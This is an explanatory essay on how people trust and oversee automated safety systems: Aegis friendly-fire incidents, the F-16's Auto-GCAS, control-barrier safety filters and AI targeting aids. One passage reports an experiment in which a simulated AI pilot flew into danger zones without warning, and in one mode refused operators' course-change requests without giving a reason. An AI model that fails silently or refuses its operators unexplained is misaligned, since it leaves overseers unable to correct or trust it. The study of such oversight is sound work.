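A more recent Aegis accident looks more like the loss of the Tornado. On the night of 21 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg was defending an aircraft carrier in the Red Sea against missiles and drones from Yemen's Houthi forces. The cruiser mistook two Navy F/A-18s returning to the carrier for anti-ship missiles and fired at them. One crew ejected just before a missile hit their aircraft. The other missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the second jet.

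The ship's IFF had been failing intermittently for weeks, as had Link 16, a network through which ships and aircraft share their positions. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the sailors on duty did not know the IFF wasn't working. They also believed all the friendly aircraft had landed. To such a crew, an aircraft without a friendly label would look like a threat. The Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) quotes investigators who blamed "expectation and false belief" that both systems were working.

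The fault was in the aircraft in Kuwait and on the ship here, but in both cases the people who needed to know about it had no warning. The sailors had more say than a Patriot crew did in 2003, but they were no better protected against a missing signal. The Navy later found IFF software problems across its Aegis fleet and, according to TWZ, spent more than $55 million correcting faults in the system.

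The crew's conduct also mattered. The Gettysburg had sailed with the carrier group on only seven of the previous 45 days. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) cites too little joint training and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning people on the ship did not challenge the decision strongly enough. After somebody radioed "Stop shooting at us", the strike group's watch officer took almost five minutes to order a ceasefire.

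Investigators were harsher on this captain than Crowe had been on the captain of the Vincennes. They called his decision "neither responsible nor prudent", and the Navy relieved him of command. Hawley's objection to hindsight applies less well here, because the investigators judged that the captain could have understood the ship's equipment problems and allowed for them beforehand. They also said people at several other levels could have prevented the shootdown.

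### Kuwait, March 2026

On 2 March 2026, local time, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait during the war with Iran. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement from the US military command for the region, said that Kuwaiti air defences had shot the jets down by mistake during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. It said the cause was under investigation.

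No official finding about the cause appears to have followed. Abraham's *Iran war* (2026), a December review of friendly-fire incidents, still gives only CENTCOM's description. Press accounts disagree about the weapon. New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) notes that anonymous sources blamed a Kuwaiti fighter jet, while others suspected a Patriot battery. If a pilot fired the missiles, the incident has little to do with how crews supervise an automated air defence system. If a Patriot fired them, investigators would still need to establish its mode, whether the F-15s' IFF was working, and what the crew saw before firing.

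## Automatic ground collision avoidance on the F-16

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) on the F-16, an American fighter, corrects the pilot's mistakes, but only in the last moments before a crash becomes unavoidable. The US Air Force began fitting the system in September 2014.

The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system is designed to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a working aircraft hits the ground, often because the pilot is disoriented or unconscious. These crashes cause 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Air Force Magazine. Amy Burns, who managed the programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told the magazine that engineers had already put six warning systems on the F-16 without changing the accident rate. The warnings often came so early that pilots ignored them or switched the systems off.

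Even a well-timed warning can't help a pilot who has passed out, as fighter pilots sometimes do in hard turns. Fighter Sweep describes an instructor calling "2 recover!" three times to a student whose aircraft was in a 55-degree dive at more than 600 knots. The student didn't respond, and Auto-GCAS began pulling the aircraft out at 8,760 feet. In that dive, falling from 17,000 feet to the ground would have taken about 15 seconds. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (Altunkaya and Özkol, 2025) cites research that puts total incapacitation after such a blackout at 28 seconds.

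### How a recovery works

Burns's description and that of Niedober, Ho and colleagues, in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, give the following sequence:

1. Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital map of terrain heights. In flight, GPS and inertial navigation place the aircraft on the map.
2. The computer continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now.
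3. It scans the map around and ahead of the aircraft and reduces the terrain to a profile of its highest points.
4. It compares the predicted path with the profile. As long as a recovery would still clear the ground, it leaves the pilot alone.
5. When the margin is almost gone, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at about 5 g, or five times the force of gravity.
6. Once the aircraft is clear of the terrain, it hands control back.

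The fourth step lets a pilot dive at the ground on purpose, for example to fire at a target, without setting the system off.

*Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a journalist's account of flying in a 1998 test version, describes how violent a recovery can be. The aircraft rolled at 180 degrees per second, with a faster onset than any pilot could command. During one recovery, a loose data cartridge smashed through the cover of its case and hit the canopy. When the danger had passed, a voice announced "You got it!"

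The 1998 team at first let the pilot override the recovery at any time, because pilots insisted on having the final say. Testing then showed that pushing in the wrong direction for 0.3 seconds could lose hundreds of feet of height. The team responded by blocking the pilot's roll and yaw inputs during a recovery, but still let him pull up harder. He could also cancel the recovery with a switch on the control stick or a 19-pound push. This let him override the veto deliberately but made it hard to do so by accident. Pilots can also disable the system in service. The first pilot it saved chose to help with the recovery and pulled 7 g.

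### Why avoiding a collision comes last

Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, set out three design rules in order of priority: do no harm to the pilot or the aircraft, do not impede the pilot's mission, and avoid collision with the ground.

Avoiding collisions is not the first priority because pilots can switch the system off, and experience with earlier systems had shown that they would if it annoyed them. A design that prevented 98% of crashes and was always left on would do better than one that prevented every crash while on, but intervened so early that pilots switched it off on a tenth of their risky flights. The second design would prevent only 90% of crashes. Fighter pilots also routinely fly low and dive steeply, so a system that put collisions first would interrupt many good manoeuvres for each bad one it caught. In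 combat, an unwanted pull-up could be dangerous.

Followed literally, though, the ranking would produce a system that never acted, because any action might impede the pilot. The designers needed to know how late a recovery had to start for pilots not to mind it, and whether starting then left enough time to save the aircraft.

### The nuisance budget

The nuisance budget is the interval between the moment when a pilot would no longer resent an automatic recovery and the last moment when a recovery would still prevent a collision with the ground. A recovery that begins before this interval is a nuisance.

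Researchers measured the time budget in test flights in 1997, as part of a joint programme with Sweden. Pilots flew towards terrain in different conditions and pulled up by hand when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated how anxious they had been when they pulled up, which helped the researchers tell whether they had done so sooner or later than they intended. The maximum acceptable time was about 1.5 seconds before the point where a hard recovery would just miss the ground.

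Earlier work had judged nuisance by height above the ground. A simplified calculation shows why time is a better measure. If an aircraft holds a constant speed *v* and its wings are already level, the height it loses in pulling out of a dive is roughly

height lost = *v*²(1 − cos *γ*) / ((*n* − 1)*g*)

where *γ* is the dive angle, *n* is the pull in multiples of gravity and *g* is 9.81 metres per second squared. At 200 metres per second in a 30-degree dive, a 5 g pull-out loses about 140 metres. The aircraft is descending at 100 metres per second, so an assumed budget of 1.5 seconds adds 150 metres. A recovery is therefore acceptable if it starts between 290 and 140 metres above the ground. The table compares this with a 60-degree dive at the same speed.

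| Height in metres | 30-degree dive | 60-degree dive |
|---|---|---|
| Latest start that works | 140 | 510 |
| Earliest start that pilots accept | 290 | 770 |
| Latest useful warning, if the pilot takes 2 seconds to react | 340 | 860 |

No single trigger height suits both dives. Triggering at 290 metres would be too late to save the aircraft in the steeper dive, and triggering at 770 metres would be far too early in the shallower one. The actual margins are larger because the aircraft also needs time to roll level and build up to 5 g.

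The last row shows the problem with warnings. Niedober and colleagues cite data showing that even an alert pilot needs at least two seconds to reliably begin a proper recovery. A warning that leaves time for this must come before the 1.5-second budget begins, so it will always feel too early. They conclude that no warning system can avoid nuisance warnings, and that designers had to automate the recovery to eliminate the pilot's reaction time.

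Waiting also gives the system better evidence about whether the pilot will pull up. Three seconds before the last possible recovery, many dives that look dangerous will end with the pilot pulling up as planned, but half a second before it, very few will. In signal detection terms, waiting raises the system's sensitivity. By contrast, Uber's system delayed braking by one second whether or not the car could still stop afterwards.

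Accounts differ on when the F-16 system acts. Koltai, Ho and colleagues say in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust* that it starts the recovery with 1.5 seconds left. Burns said her team designed it to start with between 0.25 and 0.8 seconds left. Her figures fit better with Niedober and colleagues' account, in which the 1.5 seconds had to cover all the errors in the map, navigation and predicted path. A system that started the recovery with exactly 1.5 seconds left would sometimes act early.

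Altunkaya and Özkol, whose simulated design blends the pilot's commands with the automatic system's, define a nuisance-free recovery more strictly. The aircraft's closest approach to the ground must exactly equal a preset buffer, and at least one control must be at its permitted limit until that point. The second condition matters because a pilot may resent a gentle recovery, knowing that he could have waited longer and pulled harder.

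### What the test pilots trusted

Lyons et al. and Koltai et al. both report on 15 test pilots who had flown with Auto-GCAS before it entered service. The pilots filled in a questionnaire and then gave interviews.

The pilots trusted the system mainly because it gave no false alarms, and they said it never acted sooner than they would have. They had also seen it work reliably in tests, and its manoeuvre, rolling level and pulling 5 g, was the one pilots learn in training. Most said they would be comfortable with a machine that did the whole job and told them afterwards, which is surprising because pilots value control.

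Pilots' trust depended on people as well as on the system's performance. Some pilots had begun to trust the system before flying with it because they respected the engineers. They said they were more likely to trust a new technology if a fellow pilot presented it than if a manager or engineer did.

Rumours hindered trust in Auto-GCAS. Koltai and colleagues heard gossip that it had failed on an aircraft that crashed, but that aircraft didn't have the system. Other pilots believed they had flown with Auto-GCAS when they had used a different system. Pride was another obstacle. Some pilots thought Auto-GCAS would be good for their colleagues but unnecessary for themselves, and the researchers encountered the view that flying into the ground "weeds out the weak".

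Eleven of the pilots plotted their trust in the system against what they thought it could do. They tended to start by trusting it too little, then moved close to the line where trust matched capability and stopped slightly below it. The engineers who developed the system plotted a similar path for their own trust. Both groups described this as healthy scepticism.

The graph shows how well calibrated the pilots believed they were, which is weaker evidence than a record of when they accepted or rejected the system's actions. The group was also small, and its members had worked with Auto-GCAS for a median of two and a half years, which Koltai and colleagues acknowledge may have made the results too positive. Mark Skoog, who directed the 1998 tests, co-authored both papers.

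### Pilots in ordinary squadrons

Fighter pilots outside the test programme were less welcoming at first. In AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot*, Skoog described a lot of initial resistance, followed by "a complete reversal in pilot opinion" within weeks of the system entering service. He had spent years on the project and had reason to remember it favourably, but Fighter Sweep's independent interviews also found no F-16 pilot who disliked the system.

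*AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lachance, 2015) describes the Air Force's plan for a four-year study of how operational pilots' trust developed, with visits to bases in the United States, Italy and South Korea. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports from the first year's interviews that pilots generally liked the system and trusted it appropriately, and that news of lives saved had increased trust. When the system developed faults, pilots tended to blame the hardware, which seems to have protected their trust in the system as a whole. Blaming the hardware is reasonable if a broken part caused the fault, but the same habit could lead a pilot to excuse a flaw in the software.

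The researchers were surprised to hear that activations did not harm pilots' reputations. This is good for safety, because a pilot who expects an automatic recovery to hurt their reputation has a reason to switch the system off.

The change was probably fast partly because Auto-GCAS acts so late. A pilot who obeys an ordinary terrain warning may never learn whether he needed to, but an automatic recovery begins so close to a crash that the flight data can show there was almost no time left. Squadrons can also watch the video. The first save came within about two months after the system entered service, and a second followed less than two months later. The pilot in the second save wrote to thank the laboratory and said he had known both F-16 pilots who had died in recent crashes.

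### The chevrons

A pilot can see a recovery coming. Two chevrons appear on the left and right of the head-up display, the glass screen in front of the pilot, and point towards each other. They move together as the danger grows and meet when the recovery starts. In the 1998 version, they appeared five seconds before the recovery.

The test pilots said that the chevrons helped them anticipate when the system would act, and some liked having the chance to pull up first. Others worried that a pilot could use the gap between the chevrons to judge how much lower he could safely go, since an accurate display of the remaining margin is useful in a low-level fight. Koltai and colleagues describe a heated debate over whether the chevrons should be on by default. Pilots who tested the system during development typically wanted them off, while those who tested it for operational use wanted them on.

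Three of the 15 test pilots said Auto-GCAS would change how they flew, and one said he had already felt more comfortable flying lower with it. Ho and colleagues later found that the display could also change how operational pilots flew. The evidence for this concern comes from interviews with pilots. Koltai and colleagues suggested a simulator experiment to compare how low pilots flew with and without the chevrons.

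If the system works as its designers intended and prevents 98% of crashes, riskier flying would cancel out its benefit only if pilots got into 50 times as many situations that would be fatal without it. If it prevents 80%, they would need to get into five times as many, which is easier to imagine. The bigger danger may be that pilots get used to flying more boldly and continue to do so when the system is off or in aircraft without it.

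### Lives saved and known limits

Lockheed Martin's *Saving the Good Guys with Auto GCAS Technology* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The head of the company's Israeli division gave the same figures as minimums in early December 2026, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, possibly because it is older.

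Counting saves takes some judgement. The F-22, a stealth fighter, has a simpler version of the system that uses a preset altitude instead of scanning a map. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that the Air Force Safety Center counts three F-22 saves, while Lockheed Martin considers only one definite. The F-16 count is more convincing because the system acts so late. If pilots need two seconds to react and the system acts with less than one second left, few of them could have saved themselves.

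The laboratory claims that Auto-GCAS can prevent 98% of these crashes. Lyons and colleagues describe this figure as the share of past accidents that the system was designed to prevent, so it is not a success rate from service. The number of saves doesn't give a success rate either, because it leaves out any crashes the system failed to stop.

Some of the limits are deliberate. The 1998 version went into standby when the pilot lowered the landing gear, because it would otherwise have intervened in every landing. It also switched off during air refuelling. A pilot who became disoriented with the gear down would have had no protection, and one of the two F-16 pilots killed in late 2014 had become disoriented on a landing approach. The display at least showed the word "Standby", whereas the crew approaching Guam apparently had no such notice.

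The system has other limits. When the 1998 aircraft was too slow to climb properly, a voice called "Power! Power!" to tell the pilot to open the throttle, which he could not have done if unconscious. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology* notes that the system also depends on GPS and its terrain database. An error in either could make a recovery late or needless. A sudden pull-up can also put the aircraft in the path of another one. Engineers have developed a separate system for avoiding mid-air collisions, and a combined version meant to keep either system from causing the kind of accident the other prevents.

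### Other fighters and civil aircraft

The Air Force began putting Auto-GCAS on the F-35, its newer stealth fighter, in 2019, about five years earlier than it had expected. Popular Science's *AGCAS technology saves pilots lives* later reported that 98% of the F-35s flown by the Air Force and Air National Guard had the software. The F-35 programme office estimates that the system will prevent more than 26 ground collisions over the life of the fleet.

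Older F-16s took longer to equip because their flight computers were analogue and had no software to update. Demand from other forces is still growing. After one of its F-16s crashed into the sea in January 2026, Taiwan asked the head of the US Air Force to speed up installation of the system, and the US released software for testing in July, according to 自由時報's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026). Israel is about to fit the system to its F-16s, and Aviation Week reports that the US Navy will put it on two types of carrier aircraft.

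Work on civil aircraft is at a much earlier stage. Altunkaya and Özkol mention two studies that developed path-prediction methods for light aircraft. An assessment hosted by NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, calls for serious consideration of wider use but lists interference with normal commercial flying as a possible hazard. Burns's team has done basic research on large military transports, which share some of airliners' difficulties. She said a heavily loaded transport may not be able to climb over a mountain and might do better to turn away.

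A large aircraft also can't pull 5 g. If it could manage only 2 g, the pull-out in the 30-degree example would take about 550 metres instead of 140. An airliner should never be in such a dive, but even in a gentler one, a weaker recovery has to start earlier, when the crew may still have a good reason for what they are doing and the computer has less evidence that they don't. A system like this might have saved the Superjet at Mount Salak. But its captain blamed the terrain database for the warning he silenced, and he might well have switched off an automatic recovery that used the same database if he had been able to.

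## Safety filters that share control with a pilot or driver

Safety filters alter commands to keep a vehicle or robot inside a set of safe states. Auto-GCAS does not intervene until the last second or so, and then it takes over completely. Other filters act earlier and take only part of the control, so the aircraft responds less and less as the pilot pushes towards a limit. Drivers in the largest experiment so far preferred the gradual kind, and some gradual filters are mathematically proven to keep the vehicle within its limits. But people who never feel a sharp intervention may learn less about where those limits are.

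### Permitted states and safe states

The mathematics starts with a safety function, *h*(*x*), where *x* is the state of the vehicle, such as its position, speed and altitude. Designers choose *h* so that it is zero or positive in every permitted state and negative in every forbidden one. For a car approaching a wall, *h* can be the distance to the wall.

A vehicle in a permitted state may already be unable to avoid a crash. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car travelling at 100 mph towards a wall two feet away. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no driver could stop it in time. A filter therefore has to keep the car within the smaller set of states from which it can still avoid a crash.

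For something as complicated as an aircraft, working out this smaller set exactly is usually too hard. Designers can instead choose a backup manoeuvre in advance, such as braking as hard as possible, and have the computer repeatedly simulate it from the vehicle's current state. The state counts as safe if the simulated manoeuvre stays within the limits and ends somewhere the vehicle can remain indefinitely, such as at rest short of the wall. The lowest value of *h* along the simulated path then shows how much room is left. For the car, it is the distance that would remain after an emergency stop:

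*h*_safe = *d* − *v*²/(2*a*)

Here *d* is the distance to the wall, *v* is the speed and *a* is the deceleration from braking. A car travelling at 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 8 metres per second every second, needs 25 metres to stop. If it is 35 metres from the wall, it has 10 metres to spare.

### Two ways to share the controls

A blending filter mixes the pilot's command with the backup's:

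*u* = (1 − *λ*) *u*_pilot + *λ* *u*_backup

When *λ* is 0 the pilot has full control, and when it is 1 the backup does. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, make *λ* rise smoothly as the room runs out:

*λ* = e^(−*β* *h*_safe)

The constant *β* determines how early the filter starts to have a noticeable effect. Suppose *β* is 0.2 per metre for the car, and the driver requests an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared while the backup would brake at 8.

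| Room to spare (metres) | *λ* | Resulting acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.02 | +1.8 |
| 10 | 0.14 | +0.6 |
| 5 | 0.37 | −1.7 |
| 0 | 1 | −8 |

With 10 metres to spare, the car gains speed at about a third of the rate the driver wants. With 5 metres to spare, it slows down even though the driver is still pressing the accelerator. At zero, the backup has full control, and because it works from every state in the safe set, including its edge, the driver can't force the car out of the set.

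The other approach uses a control barrier function. It lets *h*_safe fall, but more and more slowly as it nears zero:

d*h*_safe/d*t* ≥ −*α* *h*_safe

If *α* is 0.5 per second, 10 metres of room can shrink by at most 5 metres per second, and 1 metre by at most half a metre per second. The filter applies the allowed command closest to the driver's. Far from the wall, that is usually the driver's own command. Singletary and colleagues base their blend on the same theory, but the blend needs less computation because the computer doesn't have to calculate how a small change in each part of the state would affect *h*_safe.

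### Needless caution and broken guarantees

Filters like these can restrict a driver unnecessarily. One cause is a weak backup. At 20 metres per second, if the car's backup braked at 4 metres per second squared instead of 8, the filter would require 50 metres of stopping distance instead of 25. Another cause is a short prediction. Full braking from the same speed takes 2.5 seconds, so a filter that predicted only two seconds ahead could never confirm that the car would stop. It would treat the car as unsafe even with a kilometre of empty road ahead. Predicting further ahead would fix this, but prediction errors grow with time. Engineers who know that their model is imperfect may also add a safety margin, which is unnecessary whenever the model is accurate.

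A model that overestimates a car's braking is more dangerous than one that underestimates it. Suppose the filter assumes braking of 8 metres per second squared, but the road is wet and the car can manage only 5. The filter lets the car get within 25 metres of a wall at 20 metres per second before braking fully, and the car hits the wall at about 12 metres per second, or 27 mph. The proof that the filter prevents collisions is correct, but only for a car with better grip. Hobbs and colleagues warn that such guarantees become invalid when the real system differs significantly from the model.

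### Test flights against the limits

Singletary and colleagues worked with the US Air Force Test Pilot School to test their filter, Guardrails, on the X-62A, an F-16 modified for trying out experimental flight software. They completed 14 test points in five flights between 9 and 20 September 2024. To their knowledge, this was the first use of control barrier functions on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft. A human pilot flew these tests and deliberately tried to break the limits, although an AI pilot can also fly the X-62A.

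| Limit | What the pilot did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Between 0.2 and 4 g | Pulled hard on the stick | The filter capped the command at 4 g, but the measured force went slightly over |
| Between 18,700 and 22,700 feet | Pushed against the ceiling, then the floor | The aircraft stayed inside but bobbed up and down |
| A geofence, or invisible boundary in the airspace | Flew straight at it, then tried to roll towards it for about 25 seconds | The aircraft turned parallel to the boundary and stayed there |
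| Geofence, altitude floor and g together | Attacked them repeatedly for ten minutes | The aircraft respected the geofence and the floor, with slight g overshoots |

The backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn, which takes the aircraft away from a boundary without changing its altitude. A tighter turn lets the pilot safely fly closer to the boundary. An aircraft heading straight for a geofence at 200 metres per second would travel about 2.4 km further before a turn banked at 60 degrees brought it parallel, ignoring the time needed to roll into the turn. At 75 degrees the distance would fall to 1.1 km, but the turn would pull 3.9 g, close to the limit in these tests.

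The g overshoots were a mild case of model error. The designers capped only the command because they assumed that the aircraft would approach the commanded force smoothly and not exceed it. The real controls are more complicated, and the force briefly passed the limit by a fraction of a g. A small margin or a better model could have prevented this.

The aircraft bobbed because *λ* rose and fell as the pilot pushed against an altitude limit, shifting control between the pilot's push and the backup's correction. The designers could have reduced the motion by taking more control from the pilot near the limit, but they gave high priority to leaving the pilot some authority. In the altitude test, *λ* never reached 1 and the pilot kept partial control all the way to the limit, although the filter began taking some control further from the limit than it needed to.

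In some tests the aircraft also lost speed rapidly. The designers had left changes in airspeed out of their model and had set no limit to protect airspeed. An aircraft can therefore satisfy every constraint in the filter and still get into trouble that the filter doesn't check for. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on pitch and on the angle at which the wings meet the air.

Fourteen successes are also a short record. If each test had the same independent chance of failing, a system with a 19% failure rate would still pass 14 tests in a row about one time in 20. Singletary also runs a company that develops safety technology for robots from this kind of research. Because Guardrails has little performance record yet, trust in it has to rest mainly on what Lee and See call process, which here means the proof and how well the proof's model fits the aircraft.

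### Three groups of racing drivers

The flight results describe only how the aircraft behaved. In *Safety with Agency* (2025), Oh, Lidard and colleagues studied how people respond to a filter like this, using 83 participants in a racing simulator. Each drove a BMW around the Silverstone circuit, with a less powerful Mazda to overtake. They drove unaided for five minutes, then for ten minutes with whatever help their group received, then unaided for another five.

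In the middle session, 25 people had no filter, 29 had a gradual filter, and 29 had a last-resort filter, which took over completely when the car was about to leave the set of safe states. The researchers told everyone that they might be getting AI assistance, so that any placebo effect would apply to all three groups.

Both filters used the same neural network to estimate how close the car was to a collision or to leaving the track. The network was trained on 12.8 million steps of simulated driving, and the researchers did not try to prove that its estimates were correct. Thirty times a second, the gradual filter searched for the smallest shift from the driver's command towards the backup's that would keep the network's safety score from falling by more than 30% in one step. In effect, it chose a new *λ* each time. The score could still fall quickly under this rule, by up to 97% in a third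 of a second.

| Measure | Gradual filter compared with no filter | Gradual filter compared with last-resort filter |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the track | Less often | No significant difference |
| Hitting the other car | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Sense of control | No significant difference | Stronger |
| Comfort, judged by smoothness | No significant difference | Smoother |
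| Satisfaction | Higher | Higher |

The gradual filter intervened for 30.3% of the session, compared with 19.7% for the last-resort filter, but it changed the drivers' inputs less on average (0.184 against 0.305 on the researchers' scale). Drivers felt more in control with the gradual filter even though it intervened more of the time. Small corrections may bother people less, or people may not notice many of them. The study can't separate these explanations, which have very different implications for trust.

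The last-resort filter has a lot in common with Auto-GCAS, which pilots like. One likely reason the two were received differently is that the racing filter intervened more often. It was active for a fifth of the session, whereas many F-16 pilots may never experience a recovery. Pilots also recognise the Auto-GCAS manoeuvre from their training, while the simulator's backup came from a network that wasn't trained to drive smoothly. And Auto-GCAS holds its recovery until the aircraft is clear, whereas the racing filter returned control as soon as the car was safe, which can make a filter switch on and off repeatedly. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against frequent, unfamiliar takeovers than against sudden takeovers in general.

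A filter that intervenes suddenly has to be right almost every time. Hobbs and colleagues describe one pilot's view that a single needless pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch Auto-GCAS off. A filter that intervenes gradually can make more needless corrections because each one bothers the driver only slightly. Its designers are freer to have it act early, before the danger is certain, but they are also under less pressure to make it accurate.

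Drivers may have come to depend on both filters. In the group without a filter, average lap times improved from session to session. The other two groups were fastest with their filters on, slowed down without them, and finished slightly slower than the group that had never had one. None of these differences was statistically significant, so they could be noise, but they would also be expected if the filters had done some of the braking that drivers would otherwise have learned to do.

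The drivers also answered questions about the AI assistant itself. People with the gradual filter rated it as more trustworthy than people without a filter rated an assistant that did not exist, which is a low bar. Their ratings were not significantly higher than those of the last-resort group. Oh and colleagues also asked whether the assistant was predictable, which is closer to calibration, but the two questions meant to measure this barely agreed with each other. (Their reliability score was 0.175, and researchers usually want at least 0.7.)

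### An AI pilot that gave no warning

People can appreciate a filter and still be unprepared for its failure. *Run Time Assurance and Human AI Fluency*, by Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues, describes an experiment in which 27 people, nearly all with little or no flying experience, worked as analysts in a simulated aircraft. They identified ships while an AI pilot flew the aircraft along a coast. Enemy ships damaged the aircraft if it came within range. In the basic mode, the participant had to redirect the AI pilot around these ships. In another mode, control barrier functions steered the aircraft clear automatically. The experiment used a light workload of 10 ships and a heavy one of 20 ships moving three times as fast.

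A shorter paper on the same experiment, *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*, reports that the filter reduced damage under the heavy workload, though missions took longer. But sometimes the danger zones of several ships overlapped or closed in, and no command satisfied every constraint. The AI pilot then flew on into the danger zone without warning, and the aircraft took damage unless the participant noticed and redirected it. The guarantee held only when ships were far enough apart for one constraint to matter at a time, which was not the case in the busiest scenarios, where people most needed the filter.

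Agbeyibor and colleagues treat the damage as a sign of over-reliance, but some participants may have been too busy to watch the route. Under the heavy workload, 19 people (70.3%) correctly answered a question about their surroundings in the basic mode, compared with 12 (44.4%) with collision avoidance. Some of that gap may reflect a harder question, because the questions seem to have differed. The paper's example question for the basic mode was how many red targets appeared, while its example for collision avoidance was which quarter of the search area had the fewest ships. Eye tracking showed that participants looked at the control screen just as much when the filter was on.

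After seeing the filter fail, participants trusted the AI pilot less. Most said that in real life they would let it handle general navigation but would be reluctant to rely on it close to enemy ships. This is the specificity that Lee and See describe, since participants had learned to distrust the AI pilot in the situation where it failed, although it would have been better for them to learn this from a warning.

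A third mode frustrated the participants most. In this mode, they could ask the AI pilot to change course, but it sometimes refused without giving a reason. They at least knew when it had refused, whereas they got no signal when the collision-avoidance filter failed.

### When two safe commands make an unsafe one

Blending two safe commands can produce a dangerous one. If a person steers a robot arm to the left of a post while an assistant program steers it to the right, the average of the two goes into the post. Guardrails avoids this problem, at least in its model, because the backup has full control at the edge of the safe set. *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues, 2026) deals with it by applying a safety filter after the blending.

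In one experiment, ten people used a simulated robot arm in virtual reality to move three cubes into a basket while avoiding obstacles. Each person tried six set-ups. They worked with no obstacle avoidance, with a version that traded safety off against other goals, and with the new filter, each with and without the assistant program. Assistance tended to cause more collisions unless the filter was on. The filter without assistance had the fewest collisions.

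Some participants preferred to control the arm with no obstacle avoidance, and others preferred assistance with the filter. Neither group preferred the set-up with the fewest collisions. Ten people are too few for firm conclusions, and no two set-ups differed significantly in the ratings that combined workload with feelings of control, assistance and safety.

The filter also did not stop every collision. In a separate test without a human operator, the arm followed a path designed to clip the edges of a frame. It averaged 44 collisions per run with no obstacle avoidance and 17 with the filter. The filter treats safety as a strict requirement but enforces it in separate steps and with approximations, so the arm can touch an obstacle between steps.

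### Does gradual intervention hide the limit?

A pilot who feels the aircraft responding less has some warning that a limit is near, and time to change plan. A sudden takeover gives no warning by itself, which is one reason Auto-GCAS has a display that shows a recovery approaching. In the X-62A altitude test, the pilot could push against the ceiling, feel the aircraft resist, and regain full control soon after pitching down. Repeating this could teach a pilot where the ceiling is and how the filter behaves near it.

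However, one aim of that test was to change the commands so slowly that "no abrupt changes are felt by the pilot". Pilots can't learn anything from a correction they can't feel. Even when they feel one, they may not know that the filter caused it. A pilot who gets a third of the climb they asked for could blame low speed, a heavy aircraft or a fault in the controls.

Uzun and Yildiz (2026), in *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control*, cite an old concern that automation can compensate for a developing problem while giving people too little information to diagnose it. They worry most about faulty assistance. Some systems adjust how much they help according to the pilot's workload. In these systems, faulty assistance changes how the aircraft flies and therefore the pilot's workload, which can lead the system to keep allowing the faulty assistance.

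They run a model of the same pilot flying without assistance and limit how far the real flight can depart from it. In F-16 simulations with four severe kinds of faulty assistance, this prevented the limits on workload from drifting. The filter falls back on switching the assistance off and leaving the pilot to fly alone, whereas Guardrails falls back on the computer. Switching the assistance off won't save the aircraft if the pilot is unconscious, and the computer may steer it into danger if its model is wrong.

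Gradual intervention also makes it harder to learn from experience. A pilot knows when a system has suddenly taken over and can ask whether it needed to, but a driver who gets around a corner with a gradual filter may not know how much of the braking was their own. Oh and colleagues used arrows on the screen to show how each filter was changing the steering and pedals, so their results don't show what drivers would have noticed without the arrows.

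The drivers' satisfaction doesn't settle this. They had good reason to like the gradual filter, since it kept failures close to zero in the conditions they met, but they would probably have liked it just as much if the network had a flaw that ten minutes at Silverstone didn't expose. Participants in the AI-pilot study also valued the ease of mind that collision avoidance gave them, even though the same filter sometimes let them fly into danger.

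To measure calibration, researchers would need to include situations the filter can't handle and see whether people take more care in them. They could also hide the arrows and ask drivers to say when the filter is acting. Drivers who enjoyed the ride but couldn't tell when the filter was acting would probably overestimate how much of the safe driving was theirs.

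## AI decision aids for military targeting

Armed forces increasingly use decision-support systems that search through intelligence, recommend people or places to attack, and leave the decision to a person. That person can veto the machine's recommendations, whereas a safety filter checks a person's commands. Critics fear that commanders approve whatever the software proposes and so never use their veto. Four experiments, three of them with soldiers or trainee officers, found less blind approval than the critics expect. But the exercises were short and no lives were at stake, whereas real targeting staff may have to judge hundreds of recommendations a day.

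### Maven, Gospel and Lavender

The US military's Maven Smart System combines data from many sources and uses computer vision and machine learning to help identify targets. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that an Army corps with 20 people using Maven performed about as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the 2026 war with Iran, Maven reportedly gave senior commanders information within minutes that had once taken hours or days. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that AI helped US forces strike 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That averages one target every 86 seconds, but individual decisions could have taken longer, since planners could have chosen many of the targets before the war and several commanders could have been approving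 strikes at once.

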